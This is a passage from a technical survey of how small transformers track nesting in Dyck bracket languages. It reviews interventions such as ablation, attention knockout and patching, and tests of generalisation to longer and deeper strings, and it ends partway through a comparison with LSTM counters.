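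Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, avoided this problem by training the network on Dyck-(30,5) first and the probes afterwards. Their network updates a persistent state several times after each token. Linear probes could read all five places in the stack from that state, even in strings of 2,560 tokens, though neither the network nor the probes had trained on strings of more than 40 tokens. In the other sequence models they compared, the probes mostly recovered only the top of the stack or failed to recover brackets that had been open for a long time.

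## Interventions: which of these quantities trained models use

Probes can recover both depth and the type of the top bracket from trained networks, but a network may hold information that never affects its predictions. To test for an effect, researchers change one quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes. Changing attention to the top of the stack clearly affects the output. The evidence on depth is harder to interpret, because the main experiment removes depth at a point where the output may no longer depend on it.

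### Three ways to intervene

The prefix `([]{()`, whose correct close bracket is `}`, can illustrate all three methods.

*Subspace ablation* removes directions from an internal vector. If u is a direction of length 1, the component of the vector h along it is u · h, and ablation subtracts that component:

h′ = h − α · (u · h) · u

With α = 1, nothing remains along u. To remove a subspace of rank r, researchers do the same for r mutually orthogonal directions. If the network still predicts `}` after they remove the direction that a depth probe reads at position 6, later steps don't need that direction to find the bracket type. As a control, they usually remove the same number of random directions.

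*Attention knockout* blocks one position from attending to another. To stop position 6 from attending to the `{` at position 4, researchers set the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that weight zero. The softmax then scales up the other weights so that they still sum to 1. If the `{` had 98% of the weight, the other weights become fifty times larger, and the head copies a mixture of brackets that together had only 2% of the weight before.

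*Activation patching* combines two runs. The clean run uses `([]{()`, where the correct close bracket is `}`, and the corrupted run uses `([][()`, where it is `]`. Researchers repeat the corrupted run but replace one internal vector, for example the one at position 6 after the first layer, with the same vector from the clean run. If the prediction changes to `}`, the clean run's vector carried enough information to determine the answer.

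### Blocking attention to the top of the stack

Sharma and colleagues used all three methods on their two-layer networks. Blocking second-layer attention to the top of the stack lowered accuracy on distant close brackets by 0.967 on average in the four harder languages, whereas blocking a random position lowered it by 0.014. They describe the knockout in the main text as setting the attention score to zero, but in the appendix as setting it to minus infinity. Only minus infinity removes the connection, because a score of zero still contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax.

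Subtracting the drops from the original accuracies shows how completely the networks failed:

| Language | Accuracy before | Drop | Accuracy after | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.9999 | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.9981 | 0.965 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.9986 | 0.972 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

Without this one connection, the networks choose the bracket type no better than chance. They have no other way to determine it, which is unsurprising with only one head per layer.

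The result confirms that the attention pattern matters, but it doesn't show how the network finds the bracket to attend to. The accuracy of all three hand-built designs would also fall to about chance. We could distinguish the designs only by their wrong answers, and Sharma and colleagues report only accuracy.

The random control mainly shows that the knockout procedure does no harm by itself, because a randomly chosen position usually receives very little attention. It also gives weak evidence against cancellation. That design relies on matched close brackets as well, but many randomly chosen positions would still be harmless to block.

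### What patching adds

In the patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues corrupted inputs by replacing an open bracket with one of another type. They kept only the pairs of clean and corrupted inputs in which the network then predicted the wrong close bracket. They stored vectors from the clean run at five points (after the embedding and after each attention and feed-forward block) and inserted them one at a time into the corrupted run.

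At the position where the model makes its prediction, inserting a vector taken after second-layer attention restored the correct answer every time, but inserting one taken before it never did. Sharma and colleagues conclude that second-layer attention completes the retrieval.

They also call the full recovery "an architectural identity" in the appendix. After the last attention block, a transformer processes each position separately, so once the clean vector is in place, the remaining steps must give the clean output. Any two-layer transformer would show full recovery at this point, even one with random weights.

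Patching after the first layer restored essentially none of the answer, so the bracket's type reaches the predicting position in the second layer. If first-layer attention had already brought the type there, patching at that point would have restored at least part of the answer.

This experiment can't test whether the network uses depth. The clean and corrupted strings differ only in the type of one bracket, so they have the same depth at every position. If the network has a depth code that ignores type, as the hand-built ones do, patching replaces that code with an identical copy.

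Testing whether a network uses depth would require two prefixes with different depths. One could take the code for depth 1 from another prefix and insert it at position 6 of `([]{()` after the first layer. A network that matches depths would then find the nearest open bracket at depth 1, which is the `(` at position 1, and predict `)`. A network that finds the top of the stack without using depth would still predict `}`.

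### Removing depth and distance

To test whether the models use depth, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions their probe had found. Accuracy on distant close brackets did not change in the four harder languages, although the probe had recovered depth moderately well. Removing half of the component along those directions, or one and a half times as much, also made no noticeable difference.

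They tested distance in the parse tree in more detail, removing subspaces of increasing rank from the network with 64 numbers per position:

| Rank removed | Drop, distance subspace | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.197 ± 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.006 ± 0.017 | 0.301 ± 0.185 |
| 8 | 0.015 ± 0.028 | 0.485 ± 0.258 |
| 16 | 0.316 ± 0.447 | 0.625 ± 0.262 |
| 32 | 0.458 ± 0.458 | 0.751 ± 0.220 |

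The random subspaces do far more damage than the distance subspaces. This is likely because the vectors have to distinguish 20 types of close bracket, which takes many directions. A random subspace overlaps with some of those directions, while the first few directions of the distance probe seem not to.

The averages at higher ranks are misleading. If the ± values are standard deviations, those for ranks 16 and 32 are close to the largest possible for drops between 0 and 1. Accuracy must therefore have barely changed in some runs and collapsed in others. To produce these averages, it would have to collapse in about a third of the runs at rank 16 and half of those at rank 32. Sharma and colleagues say the table rules out the possibility that the network uses distance but spreads it over many dimensions. The results vary too much to support such a firm conclusion.

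### Does this show that depth is unused?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth is "not causally necessary", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They fitted the probes to vectors from the final block, and their description indicates that they removed the probes' directions from those same vectors. By then the network has already retrieved the bracket and only has to map the vectors to token scores.

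The generator that Yao and colleagues built is designed to match brackets by depth, but its final map takes as input only the retrieved bracket type and the bit that allows another bracket to open. Deleting the depth code just before this map does not change the output, so this test would wrongly suggest that the network does not use depth.

If we delete the depth code from the second layer's queries and keys, however, the head always selects the most recent open bracket, which is the wrong one after any close bracket. For example, after `([]{()`, the network would predict `)` instead of `}`.

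Another problem is that the accuracy measure covers only distant close brackets. A trained network's final map might also use depth directly to determine whether another bracket may open or the string may end. If ablation damaged those predictions, the score would not change.

Another of their results suggests that the ablation can miss information the network certainly uses. When they removed the direction their probe had found for the type at the top of the stack, accuracy fell much less than in the knockout. They take this to mean that the network uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the final map takes only the residual stream as input, so the type must be there when the network predicts the close bracket. With 20 or more types, removing one direction probably leaves enough information in the other directions to tell most types apart.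 The same may be true of depth, especially since the depth probe was far from perfect and other directions may carry part of the signal.

### Removing directions from queries and keys

Sharma and colleagues also intervened earlier, where the second layer computes its attention scores. They passed the probe's directions through the query and key weights and removed the resulting components from the queries and keys. Average attention to the top of the stack, initially about 0.98, fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. Removing the components from only the queries or only the keys also strongly reduced this attention.

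A network that matches depths should behave this way, because it needs the depth code on both sides of the comparison. Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the probe's directions help route attention, which seems to conflict with their claim that only the top of the stack matters causally. The two results are compatible if the second layer uses the directions to find the bracket and the final map does not use them.

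The evidence is incomplete because no random control is reported for this intervention, and intervening on random rank-8 subspaces of the residual stream had already halved accuracy. It is also unclear which probe supplied the directions. A probe that estimates depth as a single number has only one direction, so at least some of the 32 dimensions must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the distance probe. Keeping only these directions also disrupted attention, as expected if the discarded components help the head prefer open brackets to close ones, or recent brackets to older ones.

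Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined the queries and keys more directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer and 32 numbers per position on Dyck-(20,10), then found the directions in which the second layer's queries and keys vary most. In the first two directions, a vector's angle depends on depth and its length increases with position. This resembles the hand-built design, except that it uses vector length instead of a separate position term to favor the nearest bracket. When two keys point in the same direction, the longer one has the larger dot product with the query, so the later bracket gets more attention.

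Friedman and colleagues then kept only the top four directions of the queries and keys and discarded the other 28. On short strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the reduced network almost always made the same prediction as the original. The information in these four directions, including depth and position, is therefore enough in familiar cases. On new patterns, the two networks' predictions often differed, so the original network also relies on finer distinctions in the discarded directions.

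One of the four directions separates odd depths from even ones. Every bracket changes depth by one, so depth has the same parity as position, and the network could get this feature from its position codes without counting. But the networks' mistakes suggest that they also track depth more precisely. When a network predicted the wrong close bracket at moderate depths, its attention had mostly gone to a token two levels above or below the target. A head would make such mistakes if it matched a depth code that was imprecise but reliable about parity.

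These results are more consistent with a network that computes depth in the first layer and matches it in the second than with one that ignores depth. The depth swap described above would give stronger evidence, because the depth-matching hypothesis predicts which wrong answer the swap should produce.

### When depth is the answer

Singh's result seems to contradict that of Sharma and colleagues. In networks trained on Shuffle-k, where each bracket type has its own counter, removing a single depth direction reduced the share of entirely correct strings to nearly zero.

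The networks follow the one-layer design of Tiwari and colleagues, and all reached perfect accuracy on validation strings. Singh trained a linear classifier to predict one counter's depth from the final vectors. The classifier's weight matrix has one row for each possible depth, and singular value decomposition gives the direction along which those rows jointly have the most weight. For each counter in turn, Singh removed this direction in steps from α = 0 to α = 1 and passed the changed vectors through the final linear map without rerunning the transformer.

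For k = 2, 4, 6 and 8, accuracy on whole strings collapsed, accuracy at single positions fell less, and removing random directions had no effect. Whole-string accuracy exaggerates the effect because one wrong position makes the whole string count as wrong. If a network is right at 90% of positions and its mistakes are independent, it gets 0.5% of 50-token strings entirely right.

The difference in results comes from the tasks, since both studies removed directions at the same stage, after the last layer. After `([)` in Shuffle-2, the round counter is at 0 and the square counter at 1, so `]` may follow but `)` may not. The final map depends on which counters are above zero, and the depth direction separates zero from higher values. In Dyck-k, the final map needs the type of the retrieved bracket, and the network needs depth mainly before that, to find the bracket. Both results are therefore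 consistent with a network that uses depth in both tasks.

Singh's result therefore shows that the final map uses a direction closely related to the probe's. This is partly expected, because both were fitted to the same vectors and both have to distinguish an empty counter from a non-empty one. The result doesn't show how the network computes the counters.

The random control is also weak. If the vectors vary equally in all 64 directions, removing one direction removes less than 2% of the variation. Removing a direction that belongs to another counter would be a stricter comparison, since it should change only the model's predictions about which brackets of that counter's type are legal.

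Setting a component to zero can harm a model's performance even when the component carries no information about the prefix. Suppose every vector has a component of 3 along some direction, and the final map relies on it as a constant. Removing that component shifts all the scores. This concern applies to both studies, and replacing the component with its average value would avoid it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used such averages in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to study networks trained on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, which makes the connections easier to trace. One task was to decide whether a list should end with one square bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested.

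The network solves the task in three steps:

1. An attention head in the third layer has a value that is active at each open square bracket.
2. This head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output is the average of those values over the text so far. Gao and colleagues call it the list depth.
3. A head in the fifth layer uses this number in its query. If the number is large enough, attention moves away from a default target, and the head adds a signal for two closing brackets.

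To check such circuits, Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside them at its average value, and performance held. Removing the circuits themselves severely damaged it. They also used their account of the bracket-counting circuit to predict a failure. Because the attention head averages over the context without correcting for its length, additional text should dilute the count. The network did fail to close long nested lists correctly.

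This is the clearest causal evidence that a trained transformer computes something like depth in one layer and uses it as a query in a later one. It does not settle the question for Dyck-k, because the later head applies a threshold to the number instead of using it to find a bracket. The circuit as described also counts opening brackets without subtracting closing ones, so the count equals the depth only if no inner list has closed yet.

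### Patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

Even a head that looks like part of a known algorithm may do something else. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 networks to classify strings with one bracket type. Every training string either was correctly nested or had unequal numbers of open and close brackets, so the networks could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals.

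Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separates positions of negative depth, which the hand-built Dyck-1 recogniser marks as errors, from other positions. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on strings like `))((`, where the two rules disagree, so one would expect these heads to enforce the nesting rule.

Some kinds of these heads work against the nesting rule, since ablating them made the networks follow it more. Yet the presence of these heads had correctly predicted that the networks would follow the rule. The effect of an ablation on familiar strings was also only weakly related to its effect on the new ones, so a result measured on one kind of string may not hold for others.

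### Agreement and language models

Sharma and colleagues extended their tests to a simple form of English in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must be singular even though the nearest noun is plural. They trained four networks of the same design on sentences made from a template. Each sentence had one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, whose nouns were randomly singular or plural, and ended with a special token that prompted the network for the verb. The networks were right 99.2% to 99.4% of the time, regardless of the number of distracting nouns.

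In three of the four networks, blocking second-layer attention from this last token to the subject lowered accuracy by about 0.50, which is a fall to chance because there are only two possible answers. In the fourth network, part of the information came through the first layer, and only blocking both layers lowered accuracy as much. This network resembles the one Dyck network that relied on first-layer attention. As before, patching the embedding gave no recovery and patching after second-layer attention gave full recovery, but the full recovery is guaranteed by construction here too.

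The pilot shows that these networks depend on retrieving one earlier token, but not that they use a stack. Its sentences have no nested clauses, so the network only has to find one subject, rather than select from several whose verbs have not yet appeared. If the template always puts the subject near the beginning, the network could find it by position alone.

The comparison with depth is also loose. Sharma and colleagues treat the number of distracting nouns as the hierarchical quantity that the network encodes but does not need. The agreement rule does not involve that number, whereas depth identifies the bracket a Dyck network has to find.

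Interventions in language models trained on ordinary text and code show less tidy mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a model that predicts the closing bracket in `< u , v >` with probability 0.547. The analysis splits the model's weight matrices into small components, 158 of which contribute to this prediction. Removing one of the two most important components reduces the probability to 0.158, removing the other reduces it to 0.243, and removing both reduces it to 0.046. Attention in three layers carries information from the open bracket to the `v`. This example has only one open bracket, so it doesn't show how the model would choose among several.

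*Failure by Interference* studies closing parentheses in models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Many attention heads and feed-forward units contribute separately to the answer. Some favour the correct token on a wide range of inputs, while others favour wrong ones, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components substantially improved accuracy. Because other components may still supply the answer, blocking one connection in such a model need not reduce accuracy to chance, whereas it does in a network with a single head per layer.

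## Tests on longer and deeper strings

A network that has learned how brackets nest should also handle strings longer or deeper than those it trained on. Researchers usually test this with longer strings, which are often but not always deeper. For example, `[()()()()]` is longer than `[()]` but has the same maximum depth of 2, whereas `[(())]` reaches depth 3. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) treats length and depth generalisation as separate abilities, because common tests of length generalisation, such as copying and sorting, involve little or no nesting.

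For a network that matches depths, greater length and greater depth can break different steps:

| Step | What changes | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Position code | later positions have codes that did not occur in training | errors soon after the training length, even in shallow strings |
| Depth average | d_i/i shrinks, and so does the gap between neighbouring depths | confusion between neighbouring depths, for example about whether the string may end |
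| Matching head | more brackets compete with the top of the stack | wrong types of close bracket, especially after many closed pairs |
| Depth code | new depths have codes that did not occur in training | errors at deep positions, even in short strings |

The causal mask helps separate these causes. A prediction at position 40 depends only on the first 40 tokens, so the length of the rest of the string cannot cause an error there.

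### With and without a start token

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their networks on strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on 5,000 strings in each of two longer ranges. They counted a string as correct only if the network predicted exactly the right set of legal next brackets at every position. These are the percentages of correct strings:

| Language | Start token, length 76–100 | Start token, length 102–126 | No start token, length 76–100 | No start token, length 102–126 |
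|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.88 |
| Dyck-2 | 93.34 | 58.82 | 14.52 | 0.006 |
| Dyck-3 | 93.18 | 66.88 | 32.62 | 5.50 |
| Dyck-4 | 93.78 | 72.38 | 42.94 | 9.08 |

One string in 5,000 is 0.02%, so the figure of 0.006% must be an average over several runs or a misprint, perhaps for 0.6%. Either way, the network without a start token failed on almost every long Dyck-2 string.

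A network can get only 58.82% of strings entirely right and still be highly accurate at each position. If errors at different positions were independent, a network that was right at 99.5% of positions would get about that share of 114-token strings entirely right.

On Dyck-1, which has one bracket type, both networks stayed almost perfect at more than twice the training length, so they could still distinguish an empty stack from a non-empty one. Their failures with two or more types came from not finding the right type. The depth average could still be the cause, because Dyck-1 requires only the sign of the depth, whereas a matching head has to distinguish nearby depths such as 7 and 8.

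The positions of the errors suggest that depth was a large part of the problem for the network without a start token. Its first error in a string usually came between positions 25 and 75. In a training string of at most 50 brackets, the depth at position 40 cannot exceed 10, because every open bracket must close in the remaining ten positions. In a test string of 120 brackets, the depth there can reach 40. Prefix length therefore can't explain the errors before position 50, and greater depth is the obvious candidate. On Dyck-2, this network's accuracy was about 38% at depth 10 and fell to zero beyond depth 20.

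With a start token, most first errors came after position 80, past the end of every training string. Length may be the cause, but accuracy also fell with depth, and the experiment does not vary length and depth independently.

Oddly, accuracy on the longest strings rose with the number of bracket types. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that the training set for Dyck-4 also contains strings that use only one, two or three of the types, and suggest these strings helped. The distributions of length and depth were similar for all languages with more than two types, so shorter or shallower test strings do not explain the rise from Dyck-3 to Dyck-4.

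### Position codes beyond the training length

Capping the depth removes most of this ambiguity. Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, with the same maximum depth of 10. They compared three position codes:

- a learned vector for each position
- a fixed vector of sine and cosine values at different frequencies
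- the single number i/6000 for position i

The networks had between one and ten layers and 30 numbers per position. At training lengths, networks with at least two layers reached near-perfect accuracy on close brackets with all three codes. On the longer strings, they did so only with the single-number code.

In the learned position code, training never adjusts the vectors for positions 701 to 1,400, so they carry no usable information about order. The sine and cosine values stay between −1 and 1 at every position, but past position 700 they occur in combinations that were absent from training.

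The single position number also goes beyond its training range, reaching 0.233 at position 1,400 compared with 0.117 at position 700. This does little harm if the network uses the number as the hand-built generator does. In that generator, attention scores increase linearly with the position number, so the later of two brackets a given distance apart scores higher by the same margin anywhere in the string.

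The fixed divisor also matters. In the proof, the position code is i/n, so the attention head has to become sharper in proportion to n to prefer the latest bracket at the right depth. With i/6000, the gap between two candidates doesn't depend on the length of the string, so neither does the sharpness needed to separate them. Longer strings still have more brackets at other depths, but doubling their number raises the required lead in attention score by only ln 2, or about 0.7.

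This comparison changed both the type of position code and how the network combines it with the token vectors. The network adds the learned and sinusoidal codes to the token vectors, whereas the single number has its own cell. Yao and colleagues recommend codes that are both separate and systematic, but the experiment does not show how much each property contributes.

The results described as "near-perfect" also include some loss of accuracy on longer strings. A wider test combined 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types with maximum depths of 3, 5, 10 or 15. Accuracy on close brackets was above 99.9% for every language at training lengths and above 94% on longer strings, so in the worst case the error rate may have risen from less than 0.1% to almost 6%.

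A position code that suits brackets may be less suitable for ordinary text. Yao and colleagues trained two versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, on WikiText-103. The version that encoded each position as a single number had a validation loss of 1.55, compared with 1.31 for the version with learned codes. Hayakawa and Sato's tests on Dyck-8 showed that networks can also work without position codes.

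### How attention spreads out and what normalisation restores

Even with a suitable position code, softmax gives every visible position some weight, so each position's share tends to fall as the string grows. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a simpler task, where the network receives a list of distinct tokens and has to give equal probability to all the tokens that are not in the list.

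Their minimal network has one layer with uniform attention. After s tokens, its scores for the next token are

B + (1/s) · (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_s)

Here B is a vector that depends only on the last token, and D_j is the contribution of token j, which must lower token j's score. As the list grows, each contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/s.

Zsámboki and colleagues prove that a network can solve the task at every length if it solves it at lengths 1 and 2 and meets a condition that keeps the contributions in balance. However, the guaranteed lead of absent tokens over present ones shrinks as the string grows. If every absent token outscores every present one by more than C at lengths 1 and 2, the guaranteed lead at length s is 2C/s. A guaranteed lead of 10 at length 2 falls to 1 at length 20, where an absent token may be only 2.7 times as probable as a present one.

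The hand-built counting head has the same weakness because it outputs d_i/i. In the Python model that Gao and colleagues examined, the count of open lists also became too diluted in long contexts.

Normalisation can undo this because multiplying a vector by 1/s changes its length but not its direction. Zsámboki and colleagues use a version that divides a vector by its root mean square, without subtracting the mean, and they compare several places to put it:

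- *Pre-norm* normalises the input of each attention or feed-forward block.
- *Post-norm* normalises the residual stream after each block has added its output.
- *Peri-norm* normalises both the input and the output of each block.

A fourth design adds one more normalisation to peri-norm, right after the embedding.

Of these placements, only peri-norm corrects for a shrunken attention output. Suppose the token's own vector has length 1 and the attention output has shrunk to 0.01. Peri-norm rescales the attention output before the addition, which removes the factor of 0.01. Post-norm and pre-norm rescale only the sum, post-norm right after the addition and pre-norm at the input to the next block, so the attention output is still a hundred times smaller than the token's own vector.

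Despite the paper's title, none of these designs makes the attention weights sharper. They restore the size of the output, which is enough for an average but not always for a lookup. For example, suppose a head should copy the `(` from `([][]...[]` and scores it 5 higher than each of 999 other positions. The `(` gets 13% of the weight, so the copied vector is 13% round and 87% square. Normalisation enlarges both parts by the same factor, so the wrong type still dominates. If the other positions held all bracket types in equal numbers, their contributions would favour no type, and enlarging the vector would make the round bracket easier to read.

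Zsámboki and colleagues then trained 100 two-layer networks on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The networks had four heads, 64 numbers per position and rotary position codes, which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The researchers chose the learning rate and other training settings at random so the comparison would not depend on one well-tuned design.

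They measured the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-token probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In their strings, when either an open or a close bracket is legal, the correct close bracket has probability 1/2 and each of the eight open brackets has probability 1/16. A network that moves 0.1 of the probability from the correct close bracket to a wrong one has a distance of 0.1. Unlike accuracy, this measure also penalises a network that ranks the tokens correctly but gets their probabilities wrong.

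Designs that normalise after attention did better on longer strings than pre-norm. With other numbers of bracket types and other depths, the two peri-norm designs did best and pre-norm did worst, as the calculation above would suggest. Averaging the weights over training improved the best results slightly. The gain was larger with many bracket types, where the next token is harder to predict and the training signal is noisier.

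The distances were larger for languages with a smaller maximum depth. Zsámboki and colleagues suspect that the networks gave the end token the wrong probability, which matters more in shallow strings because the stack is empty more often. With peri-norm, the end token's score still reliably separated complete strings from incomplete ones, so these networks could detect an empty stack on longer strings even when their probabilities were wrong.

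The random settings included the small constant that prevents division by zero, which ranged from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴. The most that normalisation can enlarge a vector therefore ranges from a factor of 100 to a factor of 100,000, depending on the network. This difference alone could make some networks fail at much shorter lengths than others. The experiment also does not show which average the normalisation repaired, because it changed the design of both layers together.

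### Balanced attention and a penalty for imbalance

A network that cancels matched pairs has a different problem with longer strings. Imperfectly cancelled pairs leave a residue alongside the signal from brackets that are still open, and normalisation cannot remove the residue because it scales up both.

Wen and colleagues trained transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, where the small leftovers from matched pairs that don't fully cancel barely affect the loss. In longer strings these leftovers can add up and outweigh an open bracket, so networks whose matched pairs cancel more completely should generalise better.

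Wen and colleagues checked this prediction in two ways. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, those with more balanced attention tended to generalise better. Networks trained with an added loss penalty for departures from the balance condition also generalised better to longer strings.

The penalty is better evidence than the correlation, which could arise because some networks trained more successfully overall and became both more balanced and more accurate. Adding the penalty directly targets balance, but it might still help for another reason, such as by discouraging complicated attention patterns in general. A penalty of similar strength that made attention simpler without making it balanced would test this.

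The result also suggests measuring the degree of balance in a trained network. This gives some indication of how the network will behave on longer strings, even though its attention maps can look arbitrary and differ from run to run. It should hold mainly for networks that spread their attention, because in a network that puts nearly all its attention on the top of the stack, closed pairs contribute almost nothing whether they are balanced or not.

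### Up to eight times the training length

A network can also fail on long strings because it would not have learned the task at that length even if trained on it. Altabaa and colleagues tested this separately by training and testing networks on strings of the same size. The networks had four layers and rotary position codes, and the strings had 8 to 256 pairs of brackets. After every token, the network had to predict the set of legal next tokens. A size counted as solved if, for some amount of training data, at least one of five runs got at least 90% of strings entirely right.

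When the maximum depth was 4, the networks solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size. Without a depth limit, they solved both only up to 64 pairs, or 128 brackets. Their failures above that size cannot be due to unfamiliar positions or lengths, because the training strings were as long as the test strings.

Two differences between the languages may explain the gap. Strings without a depth limit get deeper as they get longer. A random one reaches a depth of about 13 with 64 pairs and about 19 with 128. These strings also empty the stack less often. We calculate that a random string of 128 pairs returns to depth 0 about three times, including at the end, whereas a string with a maximum depth of 4 does so more than twenty times.

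The failed Dyck-1 networks seem to have failed to detect when the stack was empty. They got 20% to 33% of strings right for strings of 128 pairs or more. A network that always assumes the stack becomes empty only at the end would get about 25%.

To test length generalisation, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested them on strings of up to 256 pairs, eight times the longest training length. They trained five networks for each combination of three network sizes and nine ways of handling position, including no position code, for a total of 135 networks per language. A network passed if it got at least 90% of strings right at every length tested.

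Only one network passed on any of the Dyck languages tested, and that was Dyck-1 without a depth limit. The network had four layers, a start token and no position code, like the hand-built program that counts brackets by uniform averaging. No network passed on Dyck-2 without a depth limit, or on either language with a maximum depth of 4.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* offers a theory of when transformers should pass such tests. As Altabaa and colleagues summarise it, the theory describes an ideal learner that sees all inputs up to some length and selects the least complex transformer that fits them. If a C-RASP program of the right kind solves the task, the selected transformer also works on longer inputs. The right kind of program depends on the positional encoding.

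The intuition is that the same program solves the task at every length, so its complexity does not grow with length. A wrong solution can be chosen over it only if it is no more complex, and every wrong solution fails at some length. If only finitely many solutions are that simple, training on strings up to some finite length rules out all the wrong ones.

C-RASP has programs for Dyck-1 and for every Dyck-(k,D), but not for Dyck-2. It correctly predicted the results for the two languages without a depth limit, but not for bounded Dyck-1 or bounded Dyck-2. Across all the tasks that Altabaa and colleagues tested for length generalisation, its predictions matched 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any of the other six theories.

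The theorem concerns an ideal learner and guarantees success only for sufficiently long training strings, so these misses do not refute it. Strings of 32 pairs may be too short, and ordinary training may not find the least complex solution. One success in 135 attempts against none is also weak evidence of a real difference between bounded and unbounded Dyck-1. Huang and colleagues trained a network for Dyck-(1,4) on strings of up to 50 tokens, and a simple counting program derived from it matched the network on strings of up to 150.

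The results look much worse than those of Yao and colleagues, but the two tests differ in several ways:

| | Yao and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Longest training strings | 700 tokens | 64 brackets |
| Longest test strings | 1,400 tokens | 512 brackets |
| Measure | share of close brackets predicted correctly | share of strings with no error at any position |
| Position code that worked | i/6000 | none, with a start token, in one run |

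Scoring whole strings rather than individual close brackets makes a large difference. A string of 256 pairs has 513 positions at which the network can make a mistake. If errors are independent, the network has to be right at 99.98% of positions to get 90% of such strings entirely right. A network that predicts 99% of close brackets correctly would count as near-perfect in the earlier study but would get no more than about 8% of these strings right. Altabaa and colleagues also did not include the single number i/6000 among their nine options, so their results do not contradict its success at twice the training length.

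Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of their tasks, including the Dyck languages, to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 (August 2025), with reasoning switched off. None solved any of the Dyck tasks at 128 pairs. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks but still failed the Dyck tasks. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, which requires the model to list the legal tokens after every prefix, so the result is weak evidence about how well these models track brackets.

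### Depths that never occurred in training

If no training string goes deeper than 10, the data fit a language with a depth limit of 10 and a language with no limit equally well. It is therefore reasonable for a network not to predict an eleventh nested bracket. A fairer test of generalization to greater depths supplies a prefix that is already deeper than 10 and checks whether the network closes the brackets in the right order.

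Richard (2024), in *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, studied how transformers complete prefixes of this kind. Richard derived the weights of a simple transformer, whose token vectors each contain only one number, directly from a single training sequence. The network fits that sequence perfectly, and Richard proved that it correctly completes any other prefix, however deep.

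The architecture can therefore express a rule that works at every depth, but networks of the same family did not learn one through gradient descent, the usual training method. They needed many training examples and large vectors to reach high accuracy on prefixes nearly as deep as those in training, and they failed when the gap in depth widened. Richard's analysis uses learned position codes, and a deeper prefix also needs more open brackets, so some of the trained networks' errors may come from unfamiliar positions instead of unfamiliar depths.

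The hand-built codes would behave differently on deeper strings. Yao and colleagues' code is the same for all depths from D + 2 upwards, so a generator built for D = 10 could confuse open brackets at depths 13 and 14. Hayakawa and Sato's code has no such cut-off, so errors would appear more gradually. A network with a separate direction for each depth up to 10 would have none for depth 11. Plotting accuracy at each additional level of depth, with length held fixed, could therefore help identify which code a trained network uses.

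Results on nested logic are slightly more hopeful. *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports "mild signs of depth extrapolation" in large models trained from scratch on many logical expressions of limited depth. General-purpose language models struggled with highly nested expressions, even after fine-tuning or with step-by-step reasoning, because small errors spread through the nested steps. However, evaluating an expression is harder than matching brackets. The result at each level feeds into the next, so a model could track the nesting perfectly and still get the answer wrong.

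Building a stack into the transformer can remove the need for a depth code. In one common type of trainable stack, the network gives each token three weights, for adding an item, removing one and leaving the stack alone, and the new stack is the weighted average of the three results. The same operations work at depth 3 and at depth 30 if the stack has enough room. Length still matters because uncertainty builds up. If the right operation gets 99.9% of the weight each time, the fully correct sequence of operations has only about 61% of the weight after 500 tokens. The layer also has to update its stack one token at a time, so the transformer loses some of its parallel processing. A network with a stack also may not use it as intended. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite 2018 work by Hao and colleagues, in which recurrent networks with an added stack generalised better on Dyck languages, although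 their computations did not emulate a stack.

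## Comparison with recurrent networks: counter neurons and stack states

A recurrent network can keep the depth as a running total in its state, whereas a transformer has to compute it again at every position. Researchers have found such totals in trained recurrent networks by plotting single units. Hewitt and colleagues have also shown how a recurrent network can store a whole bounded stack.

### How an LSTM cell counts

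The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that stores information in memory cells. Each cell holds one number c, which changes at token t according to

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate g_t lies between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain how to turn a cell into a counter. Both gates stay at 1, and the candidate is +1 for an open bracket and −1 for a close bracket. On the running example, the cell then holds the exact depth:

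| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
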